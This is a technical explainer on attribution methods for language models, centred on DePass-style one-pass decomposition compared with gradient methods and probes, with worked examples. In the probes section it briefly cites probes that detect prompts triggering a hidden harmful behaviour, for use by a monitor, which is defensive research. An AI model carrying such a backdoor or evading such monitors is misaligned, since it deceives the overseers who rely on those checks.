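# Explaining language model outputs without gradients or training: one-pass decomposition compared with gradient methods and trained probes

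## What an attribution method is asked to explain

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input or model contributed to it. For a language model, the scores might show which words of a prompt led to a particular answer. Engineers use them to trace an invented fact in a summary, and safety researchers use them to find the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful reply. All attribution methods start from the same computation, but they analyze it differently. Some split up the numbers from a single run of the model, while others delete words and run the model again, compute gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes), or train a small extra model.

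### From tokens to a next-token score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

If the model picks "Paris", it appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Language models are usually decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a series of additions, and most attribution methods build on that description.

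The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. This vector is the starting value of a running sum, called the residual stream, at the token's position. Each layer adds to the sum twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. At position i it compares the query with the keys of all positions j up to i, and softmax turns the results into attention weights:

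a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds to position i the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j, after multiplying it by an output matrix. Queries and keys thus settle how much comes from each position, and values settle what arrives. A token can affect the output through either route. In the France prompt, a head at "is" might fetch information from "France" because the word "capital" had shaped its query.

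The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the residual vector with a set of input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The output of that function, the neuron's activation, scales a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds up these scaled vectors. Newer models vary the details. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has a mixture of experts, meaning many MLPs and a router that selects only a few of them for each token.

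The model also normalises the residual vector before each of these blocks. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, divides only by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so no part of the sum passes through independently of the rest. Treating the divisor as a constant makes the step linear, so each part then passes through on its own.

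After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of that final vector with the "Paris" column. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too, once the last divisor is held constant:

logit(Paris) = embedding term + Σ attention-head terms + Σ MLP terms

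Researchers call reading off these terms direct logit attribution. It gives each component's exact contribution but does not trace that contribution back to the words of the prompt. A late MLP may supply a large term, but that term can depend on every word of the prompt through many nonlinear softmaxes, activation functions and divisors. Much of the disagreement between methods arises because there is no single correct way to divide a nonlinear function's output among its inputs.

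### Attribution and faithfulness

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input token or internal component contributed to one output. The scores explain a number called the target. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation in general, which also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals, and from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. In their account, every additive attribution needs a baseline against which to measure contributions, such as an all-zero input, an average input or a sample from the training data. Different baselines can give different scores for the same prediction. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

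An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's computation depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation. This may be worse than giving the judge no explanation. Similarly, for the France prompt, scores that highlight "capital" and "France" would look right to readers even if the model had relied on something else.

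Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because a model's decision process can't be observed the way its outputs can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes how researchers instead rely on proxies, such as removing the top-scored tokens and checking how the target changes, and how these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

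"Depended on" can refer to what went into the sum on this run or to what would have changed the result had it been different. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found that the two differed in GPT-2 small, on a task where earlier experiments had established which attention heads matter. When they replaced the prompts with matched ones that did not contain the task, those heads lost much of their credit. Components in the first layer kept high credit on both sets of prompts, much as a constant term would, so their credit was a poor guide to what the task required, even though it accurately recorded what went into the sum.

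### How the target changes the question

Suppose the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Explaining the logit of "Paris" alone can mislead, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A component that adds 5 to every logit gets a credit of 5 for "Paris" without making "Paris" any likelier.

Using a logit difference as the target, such as logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), cancels anything added equally to both logits. This difference also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, since softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025).

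Someone has to choose the alternative, though, and that choice changes the question. If the alternative is "Rome", the scores are about why the model named this country's capital rather than another country's, so "France" should matter most. If it is "Lyon", they are about why the model named the capital rather than another French city, so "capital" should matter more. If it is "a", they are about why the model named a city at all.

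*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) reports that the input tokens used to explain a GPT-2 prediction change with the alternative it is compared to. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A gradient-based score for "barking" alone usually gave the most weight to the token just before it, "from". That token rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking". The scores highlighted "dog" when "barking" was compared with "crying", and "stop" when it was compared with "walking".

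They then used sentence pairs in which grammar determines the relevant word, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Across 12 sets of these pairs, contrastive scores agreed with the grammar better overall than single-token scores, which did not always beat random numbers. This is evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness, because the researchers decided beforehand which word ought to matter. Methods that use no gradients can also explain the same target. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) scores each token by what it adds to the logit difference.

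Probabilities are easier to understand than logits, but the same change in logit moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If a model is choosing only between "Paris" and "Rome" and their logits are equal, adding one unit to the logit for "Paris" raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If "Paris" is already 5 units ahead, the same increase raises its probability from 0.993 to 0.998. When probability is the target, a word in the input can therefore seem negligible only because the model was already confident.

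Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of target changes the ranking of prompt tokens. He ran integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the real input, on 120 questions with the model OLMoE-1B-7B. He used the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token in turn as the target. The resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The size of the gap may differ for other methods. With a single gradient, for instance, probability and log-probability give the same ranking, because one gradient is a positive multiple of the other.

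The target can also be a whole response. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by comparing the response's probability given the whole prompt with its probability once that token's information is dropped. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so a large score means the token made the response much more likely.

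Longer responses raise a further problem, because the model's own earlier words become part of its input. If the model writes "Paris, on the Seine", "Paris" may well receive much of the attribution for "Seine". In Nguyen's experiment, the generated tokens received 29% of the attribution and the user's question received 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that only format the chat. A reader could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

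When he kept the generated tokens in place but let only prompt tokens receive credit, the new ranking of prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the old one. For someone debugging an invented fact in a summary, credit to the model's earlier words points to a problem in how it generates text, while credit restricted to the source document points to a passage there. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with its target, the parts that could receive credit, and whatever was held fixed.

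### Two ways of sorting the methods

"Gradient-free" and "training-free" are separate properties, though people often treat them as if they went together. A method is gradient-free if it needs no backward pass, the computation that runs from the output back through the network to obtain gradients. It is training-free if it fits no new parameters.

| | Fits no new parameters | Fits new parameters |
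|---|---|---|
| **No backward pass through the model** | One-pass decomposition, deletion | Fitted surrogates, probes |
| **Backward pass through the model** | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, relevance propagation | Learned masks |

One-pass decomposition splits the model's internal vectors into parts, for example one per input token, and carries them through the network. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their original values. Deletion removes part of the input and reruns the model, so it needs no gradients but may need many runs. Gradient saliency scores tokens by the gradient at the actual input. Relevance propagation distributes the target's value backward, layer by layer, using rules that replace the ordinary gradient.

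Methods that trace credit from the output back to the input can belong to different categories. Chen and colleagues trace credit in this direction, but they calculate it from quantities saved during one forward pass and take no gradients, so their method belongs with one-pass decomposition.

A fitted surrogate is a simple, often linear, model trained to imitate the language model's outputs on many altered copies of one prompt. Its coefficients serve as the scores. Learned masks are switches on parts of the network, and researchers tune them using the model's gradients.

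A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. Training a probe requires labelled examples but no backward pass through the language model. Probes often appear alongside attribution methods, which try to explain what produced an output, but a probe only shows what information can be read from an internal state.

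A probe on the France prompt might detect with high accuracy that the text concerns Europe. Barez and colleagues stress that such a result does not show the model used the information, since later layers may ignore it. Low accuracy does not prove the information is absent either, because the probe may be too simple to find it. Sometimes it is enough to know that the information is present. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that separated prompts triggering a hidden harmful behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC above 99% (100% is perfect separation, 50% is chance), which is useful for a monitor whatever the mechanism. Hong and colleagues point out that a probe does not identify which input tokens caused its reading. To find them, one can make the reading the target of an attribution.

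### Two toy models

Two small functions expose the hard cases without the bulk of a transformer.

In the routing example, one attention head chooses between token A, which carries the value 0, and token B, which carries the value 10. A third token, Q, carries no value and gets no attention weight. It only sets the strength q of the query. The head's score is 0 for A and q·ln 9 for B, so softmax puts a weight of sigmoid(q·ln 9) on B, where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The output is

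logit = 10 · sigmoid(q · ln 9)

With q = 1, the weights are 0.9 on B and 0.1 on A, and the logit is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. With q = 0, the weights are equal and the logit is 5. In both cases the whole logit comes from B, but its size depends on Q.

Real models contain this kind of steering. GPT-2 small can complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier experiments had shown that some of its attention heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of other heads, which copy a name to the output. Chen and colleagues recovered the same link, with the suppressing heads ranking first among the heads that feed the copying heads' queries and only tenth among those that feed their keys.

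The redundancy example has two inputs, either of which is enough:

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

Suppose a function f of two inputs equals 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 when both are 0. If both inputs are 1, changing either one alone to 0 leaves f unchanged. A prompt that states the same fact twice can behave like this. Components inside a model can too. Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments in which later components compensated after researchers altered an earlier one.

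## Splitting an output among its inputs in one forward pass

Direct logit attribution divides a logit only among attention heads and MLPs. One-pass decomposition divides it among the prompt tokens. To keep each token's information separate, it replaces the single vector at each position with a set of vectors that add up to it, one per prompt token, and carries the set through the whole network. A token's score is the amount its vector adds to the logit.

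Hong and colleagues presented their version, DePass (short for "decomposed forward pass"), at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It can split the computation by token, attention head, neuron or direction in the residual stream.

### The DePass procedure

DePass takes the normalisation divisors, attention weights and neuron activations from the model's ordinary run and treats them as constants. Let x_i be the residual vector at position i, and let x_{i,m} be the part of it that belongs to token m. At the embedding layer, every position holds only its own token:

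x_{i,m} = x_i if m = i, and 0 otherwise

Each layer then updates the parts in the same order in which it updates the whole vector. It starts with normalisation, where every part gets the divisor of the whole vector. For RMSNorm this is

x̃_{i,m} = γ ⊙ x_{i,m} / RMS(x_i)

where γ is a list of learned scaling factors and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Next, the attention heads move the parts between positions, using the original weights a_ij:

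y_{i,m} = x_{i,m} + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij^h W_h x̃_{j,m}

Here W_h combines the value and output matrices of head h. Suppose a head at "is" gives a weight of 0.3 to the position of "France". An earlier layer may already have moved some information from "capital" to that position. The head copies 0.3 of everything there, and the part from "capital" still counts as coming from "capital". The decomposition treats the attention weights as constants, so a token gets no credit for changing them, and Q in the routing example scores zero.

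The MLP is harder, because a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of all the parts together. DePass leaves the activation as it was and divides the neuron's output among the parts. It projects each part on the neuron's input weights f_n and turns the projections into shares with a softmax:

s_{i,m,n} = exp(f_n · y_{i,m}) / Σ_m' exp(f_n · y_{i,m'})

Each part then grows by its share of every neuron's output, where g_{i,n} is the neuron's activation and o_n its output vector:

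new x_{i,m} = y_{i,m} + Σ_n s_{i,m,n} g_{i,n} o_n

After the last layer, DePass applies the final divisor and takes the dot product of each part at the last position with the target's unembedding vector w:

score of token m = w · x̃_{last,m}

Implementing the softmax step requires some choices. The published formula projects each part before normalisation, although the neuron receives the normalised vector. This matters because softmax is sensitive to scale. Projections of 4 and 3 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, while projections of 2 and 1.5 give 0.62 and 0.38. The formula also has one set of input weights per neuron, whereas neurons in the Llama and Qwen models have two and multiply the results. A part that is exactly zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, so the code has to leave out tokens after position i, or they will receive credit for something they could not have affected.

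### A two-token example

Take a prompt of two tokens, A and B, and a model with one layer, one attention head and one neuron. Its vectors have two entries, and every normalisation divides by 1. The embeddings are (8, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B. The model predicts from B's position, where the head puts a weight of 0.5 on each token and copies what it reads without changing it. After attention, B's position holds two parts:

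from A: 0.5 × (8, 0) = (4, 0)

from B: (2, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (3, 3)

The neuron reads the first entry, so its input is 4 + 3 = 7. Its activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so its activation is also 7. The neuron adds this 7 to the second entry. The target logit is the final value of the second entry, 3 + 7 = 10. The 3 comes from B, so only the neuron's 7 still has to be divided.

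A's share under DePass is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(3)), or about 0.731. A scores 0.731 × 7 = 5.12, and B scores 3 + 0.269 × 7 = 4.88. The two scores add up to 10, and A ranks first.

Dividing the 7 in proportion to the projections instead gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 3 + 3 = 6, so B ranks first. These scores also add up to 10. There is a good argument for the proportional split in this case, since removing A's part from the neuron's input would lower the activation by exactly 4, and removing B's part would lower it by exactly 3.

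The softmax can also hide opposition between tokens. If B's embedding were (−2, 2), its part after attention would be (−3, 3) and the neuron's input would be 4 − 3 = 1, so B would have cut the activation from 4 to 1. DePass would still give B a tiny positive share of the remaining 1, because softmax shares are never negative. DePass scores can be negative for other reasons, such as when a token gets a share in a neuron that lowers the target logit.

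### Why the scores always add up

The scores in the example sum to the logit, and the same holds in a network of any depth. Suppose that at the input to a layer, the parts at each position i sum to the residual vector, so that Σ_m x_{i,m} = x_i. This is true at the embedding layer, where each position has only one nonzero part.

Normalisation multiplies all the parts at a position by the same factors, so they add up to the normalised vector:

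Σ_m x̃_{i,m} = γ ⊙ (Σ_m x_{i,m}) / RMS(x_i) = x̃_i

Attention with constant weights is linear, so summing over tokens gives back the model's own result:

Σ_m y_{i,m} = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij^h W_h x̃_j = y_i

For the MLP, the shares of each neuron sum to 1:

Σ_m Σ_n s_{i,m,n} g_{i,n} o_n = Σ_n g_{i,n} o_n (Σ_m s_{i,m,n}) = Σ_n g_{i,n} o_n

The parts sum to the MLP's actual output, so they also add up to the residual vector at the end of each layer, through to the last. The unembedding step is linear too, so the scores sum to the logit.

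The proof uses only the fact that the shares sum to 1. The parts would still add up at every layer if we assigned every neuron's whole output to the first token, or drew the shares at random and rescaled them. Checking the sum can catch a bug in the code, but it can't distinguish good shares from random ones. Hong and colleagues list faithfulness and completeness together as a guarantee of the method, but the proof establishes only completeness.

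The inputs' scores can change while their total stays the same. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) examines this in models that caption videos with sound. Its method also holds attention weights and divisors constant. Each neuron in these models multiplies two projections. If its input has two parts, the product has the form (p1 + p2)(q1 + q2). The term p1q1 belongs to part 1 and p2q2 to part 2, but p1q2 and p2q1 belong to both. Cascone and colleagues proved that any fraction λ of these mixed terms can go to the part that supplied p, and the rest to the part that supplied q, without changing the total.

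They then varied λ from 0 to 1 and recalculated the scores. For words naming a sound, such as "crying", in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the share of the logit assigned to the caption's earlier words rose from 5% to 28%, while the share assigned to bias terms and to tokens before the video and audio fell from 59% to 23%. Video still contributed more than audio in all nine models at every λ they tried. Because this ranking holds across many sharing rules, it is more reliable than a percentage from any one of them.

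The proof also assumes that the model has no biases, constants that a network adds regardless of its input. Llama models have none, but Qwen2 models, which Hong and colleagues also tested, add one to every value vector. This constant doesn't come from any token, yet Cascone and colleagues traced a median of 37% of the logit to value biases in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. A complete decomposition of these models' outputs needs either a separate part for the biases or a rule for sharing them among the tokens.

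### Earlier token-wise decompositions

Researchers had tried both solutions before DePass. In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) kept the biases in a separate part. They worked with decoder models, started from one part per token, and held the attention weights and divisors constant. At each neuron, they replaced the activation function with its tangent line at the neuron's actual input. Each part received its projection times the line's slope, and the intercept went into the bias part.

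*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) divides each bias among the tokens. It was applied to classifiers built on BERT, an encoder model in which every position can use information from the whole text. A token's share of a bias depends on the size of the dot product between the bias and the token's part. For the neurons, *DecompX* replaces the activation function with a straight line from the origin to the actual point on the function's curve, which is the proportional rule from the two-token example.

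For ReLU the tangent and the line through the origin are the same, but many models use smoother functions such as GELU. Suppose a GELU neuron receives an input of 1, made up of a part of 0.6 and a part of 0.4. Its output is 0.84, and the three methods divide it differently:

| Method | Credit to the 0.6 part | Credit to the 0.4 part | Left for the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line (Oh and Schuler) | 0.65 | 0.43 | −0.24 |
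| Line through the origin (Modarressi and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Softmax (Hong and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.84.

Oh and Schuler turned their parts into an importance score by subtracting one token's contribution from all the logits, applying softmax again, and measuring how far the log-probability of the next word fell. This resembles deleting the token, but the attention weights and everything else still come from a run that included it. They used the score to find the most important context word for each of 162,882 words predicted by a small model, OPT with 125 million parameters. The best predictor of a high score was how often the two words occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do. Grammatical links and references to the same person or thing explained less. When the model predicted a personal pronoun, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier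 mention of the same entity only 27% of the time. Picking the most recent word of the same grammatical type did better, at 37%.

These results are informative about OPT only if the decomposition is faithful. Oh and Schuler found that their scores correlated weakly with attention weights and with the size of gradients. The scores therefore measure something different, but this doesn't establish that the decomposition is faithful.

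Modarressi and colleagues designed DecompX to avoid a loss of information in earlier methods for encoders. Attention rollout, a common method, summarised each layer as a table of how much each position took from every other position, then multiplied the tables together. These tables leave out the direction of each contribution, so they can give a large weight to a vector that later layers ignore. DecompX keeps the whole vectors and carries them through the classification head, the last few operations that turn BERT's output into class scores. Each token then has a positive or negative score for every class. When the researchers left out one part of the method at a time, leaving out the classification head worsened the results of their deletion test the most, more than leaving out the MLPs. Leaving out the biases hardly changed the test result, but it assigned a disproportionate share of the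 credit to separator tokens.

DecompX was limited to text classifiers, and a lack of computing resources prevented a test on GPT-2. Hong and colleagues extended the idea to generative models, allowed starting points other than tokens, and replaced the line through the origin with the softmax. They say they arrived at the softmax heuristically and chose it because it did better than two alternatives in their deletion tests. The official code, TsinghuaC3I's *DePass Attribution Toolkit*, lets users change the sharing rule, so a DePass score is hard to reproduce unless its author reports the rule used.

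### Scores for "The capital of France is"

Hong and colleagues published DePass scores for this prompt with two targets, "Paris" and "known" (as in "known for its museums"). They also published integrated gradients scores, which add up to 1, so the two methods' scores need to be compared on the same scale. The last column below shows the published scores for "Paris" minus those for "known".

| Token | DePass, "Paris" | DePass, scaled to sum to 1 | Integrated gradients, "Paris" | DePass, "Paris" minus "known" |
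|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

The first column adds up to 17.12, the logit of "Paris". Both methods give "capital" the highest score, but DePass gives "France" 30% of the credit and integrated gradients gives it none. The DePass scores look more plausible, since nobody could name the right capital without knowing the country. If the model also answers correctly for other countries, it must have used "France" somehow, but that doesn't show that 30% is the right amount. Integrated gradients might also give "France" more credit with a different baseline.

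The last column is valid because DePass splits the residual stream without using the target token. The parts are the same for "Paris" and "known", and only the unembedding vector changes, so each input's score for the logit difference is its score for "Paris" minus its score for "known". In the last column, "France" scores higher than "capital", because much of the score for "capital" in the first column came from something that also raised "known".

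Another published example is harder to judge by eye. The prompt pairs grape with purple and banana with yellow, then asks for the colour of an apple, and the target is "red". Integrated gradients puts 98% of the credit on the colon after "banana", which is hard to justify. DePass gives 4.16 to "apple" but 5.25 to "pur", the first piece of "purple". The model may have relied on "purple" to work out that a colour should come next, or the softmax may have given "pur" too much credit, but the scores alone can't show which.

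### Splitting by word, head, neuron or direction

The procedure can start from any set of vectors that adds up to the residual stream, not just one part per token, and the proof of completeness still applies.

The simplest change is to treat a whole word as one part when the model's vocabulary breaks it into pieces. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the three pieces of "Darrieux" scored a total of 6.05 (2.00, 2.69 and 1.36), while the word scored 4.12 as a single part. Grouping would make no difference under the line through the origin, because a group's credit is the sum of its members' credits. Grouping does matter with a softmax, because three pieces add three terms to the denominator and a whole word adds one. Words that break into many pieces can therefore gain credit from the way they are split.

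To score the attention heads in a chosen layer, DePass starts the decomposition at that layer, with each head's output as one part and everything already in the residual stream as another. The parts then pass through the remaining layers as before. Unlike direct logit attribution, which counts only what a head adds directly to the final sum, DePass also counts what later MLPs and heads do with the head's output. It does not count the output's effect on later attention weights.

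The same split works for neurons, with one part for each neuron's output and one for the rest of the stream. But an MLP layer in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, and a softmax shared by all the parts can give the neurons most of the credit even when they contribute almost nothing. Suppose the rest of the stream has a projection of 5 on some later neuron, while the 11,008 single-neuron parts have projections near 0. The rest of the stream supplies practically all of the later neuron's input but gets only exp(5) / (exp(5) + 11,008), or about 1.3%, of the credit. This need not distort a ranking of the neurons against each other, because they all gain about equally, but it would make their combined total misleading.

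The target can change as well as the starting split. Projecting the parts on any direction at any layer shows which tokens contributed information along that direction. The direction might come from a probe for truthfulness or from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes a model's activations as combinations of many features, some of which people can name. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such feature responds to text about climate change. In a sentence about urban planning, its activation at the word "change" was 15.7. When Hong and colleagues divided this up, they found that the preceding word, "climate", contributed 16.5 and "change" itself only 0.6, with negative contributions from other words making up the difference.

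The last kind of split separates a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the residual stream, from everything else. If P is the matrix that projects a vector on the subspace, the two starting parts at position i are

x_{i,1} = P x_i and x_{i,2} = (I − P) x_i

where I is the identity matrix. Hong and colleagues used this to separate language from meaning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They translated factual prompts into several languages and trained a classifier to recognise the language from the model's activations. The classifier's weights defined the language subspace, and the remaining directions stood for meaning. (Because it relies on a trained classifier, this use of DePass is not training-free.) They made the split at layer 15, carried both parts to the last layer, and looked at which tokens each part favoured on its own.

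In one prompt, the model had to give the native language of the Dutch mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The language part favoured "a", "the" and "an" for the English version of the prompt, and "nicht", "keine" and "eine" for the German one. The meaning part's top token was "Dutch" for the English, French and German versions. The French and German versions also produced "Holland", in English spelling.

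The results were less clear in a second example, which asked Qwen2-7B-Instruct where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died (Minneapolis). "Minneapolis" was the meaning part's top token for the French, German and Spanish prompts. For the English prompt, it was not in the top five, and the language part favoured "San" and "New", which look like the beginnings of city names.

The researchers also plotted the language part for many prompts and found a separate cluster for each language. Some clustering was inevitable because they had picked the subspace for its ability to tell languages apart. The decoded tokens are better evidence because the classifier's training didn't involve them, but the softmax makes them harder to interpret. When both parts project close to zero on a neuron, the softmax assigns each about half of the neuron's output, even if the language part holds very little of the residual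 vector. Repeating the experiment with a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the language part's output comes from the chosen subspace and how much from the softmax.

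## What one-pass decomposition holds fixed and the errors that follow

Because DePass holds attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed, it misses the influence tokens have by changing those values. Its rule for dividing each neuron's output among tokens can also give credit to tokens that had no effect. Neither error is visible in the total, so users have to look for them in other ways.

### Credit for steering attention

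In the routing example, a decomposition with frozen attention attributes all 9 points of the logit to token B and none to Q. But 4 of those points depend on Q, since setting q to 0 lowers the logit to 5.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a prompt contains a long document followed by a question about it. The question may work mainly by directing attention heads to the right passage, in which case the decomposition will attribute most of the answer to the passage. That helps someone who wants to know where the answer came from, but it would be wrong to conclude that the question had no effect.

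Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. DePass follows what the heads move, but it does not explain how queries and keys settle where the heads take it from. Covering that part would mean splitting the score that a head computes before softmax, which multiplies a query by a key. If the query and the key each consist of M parts, one per token, the score becomes

q_i · k_j = Σ_m Σ_n q_{i,m} · k_{j,n}

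which has M² terms. With 1,000 tokens, there could be a million terms for a single pair of positions in a single head. Each term also belongs to two tokens at once, and it affects the output only through a softmax, where a higher weight for one position lowers all the others. Hong and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

In GPT-2 small's name task, a decomposition that freezes attention would miss the link between the heads that suppress the repeated name and the heads that copy a name to the output. Such a decomposition follows only the value route into the copying heads. When Chen and colleagues traced the inputs to those heads, the suppressing heads appeared on the query route every time but never on the value route.

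Freezing the normalisation divisors has a similar effect. Suppose the final vector is the sum of (3, 0) from one token and (0, 4) from another, and the logit is the first entry after RMSNorm. The divisor is √((3² + 4²)/2) = 3.54, so the logit is 0.85, and the decomposition assigns all of it to the first token. Without the second token, the divisor would be 2.12 and the logit 1.41. The second token therefore reduces the logit by 40% but receives a score of zero.

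### Sharing a neuron's output

The softmax is one of three sharing rules that Hong and colleagues tried. Their linear-norm rule subtracts the smallest projection from all of them and divides the results by their sum. Their linear-weighted rule shares the output in proportion to the projections, much as DecompX does. They compared the rules on Llama-2-7b-chat with Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". After removing some of the tokens, they measured the average percentage change in the probability of the correct answer:

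| Tokens removed | Softmax | Linear-norm | Linear-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored 10% | 80.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Highest-scored 20% | 87.1 | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Highest-scored 50% | 98.2 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Lowest-scored 10% | 43.5 | 54.9 | 71.6 |

A good attribution should produce large changes in the first three rows and a small one in the last. The softmax did best in all four. But removing the tokens it ranked lowest still changed the probability by 43.5%, so a low DePass score does not mean that a token is unimportant.

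This test mainly checks the order of the tokens, and the softmax can get the order right while being badly wrong about the size of the scores. Suppose ten tokens have parts at some position, and a neuron's input weights give a projection of 2 for one of them and 0 for the other nine. The one token supplies the neuron's entire input, but its share of the output is only

exp(2) / (exp(2) + 9 · exp(0)) = 7.39 / 16.39 = 45%

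The nine inactive parts get about 6% each, or 55% together. Because exp(0) is 1, a part that had no effect on the neuron still gets a positive share. If n parts are inactive and one has a projection of a, the inactive parts together receive n / (n + exp(a)). Longer prompts make the problem worse. To keep the inactive parts' total below 10%, the active projection must exceed 4.4 when n is 9, and 9.1 when n is 1,000.

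Large projections cause the opposite error. With projections of 12 and 8, the second part supplies 40% of the neuron's input but is credited with less than 2% of its output.

The softmax could score best on the deletion test and still spread credit across too many tokens, because the floor adds about the same amount to every inactive token.

Leaving out parts that are exactly zero would solve little, because after the first attention layer nearly every earlier token has a nonzero part at each position. Only tokens later in the prompt would be left out. The published formula has no mask for later tokens, and the instructions for TsinghuaC3I's toolkit do not mention one, but a published example suggests that the code excludes them. In the sentence about climate change and urban planning, the sparse autoencoder feature had an activation of 35.25 at the word "climate". Hong and colleagues list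 six contributions that add up to 36.28, all from "climate" and the words before it. That leaves about −1 for everything else, including the 26 tokens that follow. If each of those had received a floor share similar to the smallest scores on the list, about 1.5, the total would probably have been far too high. Users can check their own copy of the code by confirming that the parts of later tokens are exactly zero at every position.

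The floor may explain why "The", "relationship" and "between" each contributed exactly 1.4844 in the same example. "The" and "is" also both scored 1.20 for "Paris" in the France prompt, and "of" and "is" both scored 1.41 for "known". Words that had little to do with the target would get equal scores if most of their credit came from the floor.

Rounding may be part of the explanation. The values in the climate example all fit bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with steps of about 0.008 between 1 and 2, so slightly different scores can round to the same value. Rerunning the prompt with a proportional rule would be a better test, because a score that came from the floor should then shrink towards zero.

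Proportional sharing has a different weakness, as its shares can become very large when projections nearly cancel. Projections of 10 and −9 give a neuron an input of 1, so the two parts receive 1,000% and −900% of its output. Over many layers, such shares can outweigh all the others. UNPACK, the one-pass method that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, limits them by dividing by at least 80% of the sum of the projections' absolute values. Here the minimum divisor is 0.8 × 19 = 15.2, so the shares become 66% and −59%.

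This makes the scores more stable but less complete, since about 93% of the credit disappears at this step. Without the limit, UNPACK's token rankings passed a deletion test on 8 of 15 prompts, about what chance would give. With any limit of 20% or more, they passed on all 15.

### Other one-pass designs

ALTI-Logit, the method in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, handles MLPs differently from DePass. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) proposes a method, also called Information Flow Routes, that measures importance without reference to a target. Of these methods, only UNPACK gives credit for steering attention.

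| Method | Credit for steering attention | MLP outputs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePass | None | Shared among tokens by softmax | Signed, depend on the target |
| ALTI-Logit | None | Left with the MLP | Signed, depend on the target |
| Information Flow Routes | None | Traced back as one block | Never negative, same for every target |
| UNPACK | A third each for queries and keys | Traced back through each neuron | Signed, depend on the target |

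ALTI-Logit traces only the attention terms of the logit back to tokens. For each layer, it computes how much each position's vector added to the logit through attention. These vectors already mix information from several tokens, so it divides each amount among those tokens according to their share of the vector. If two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, "upon" scores 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

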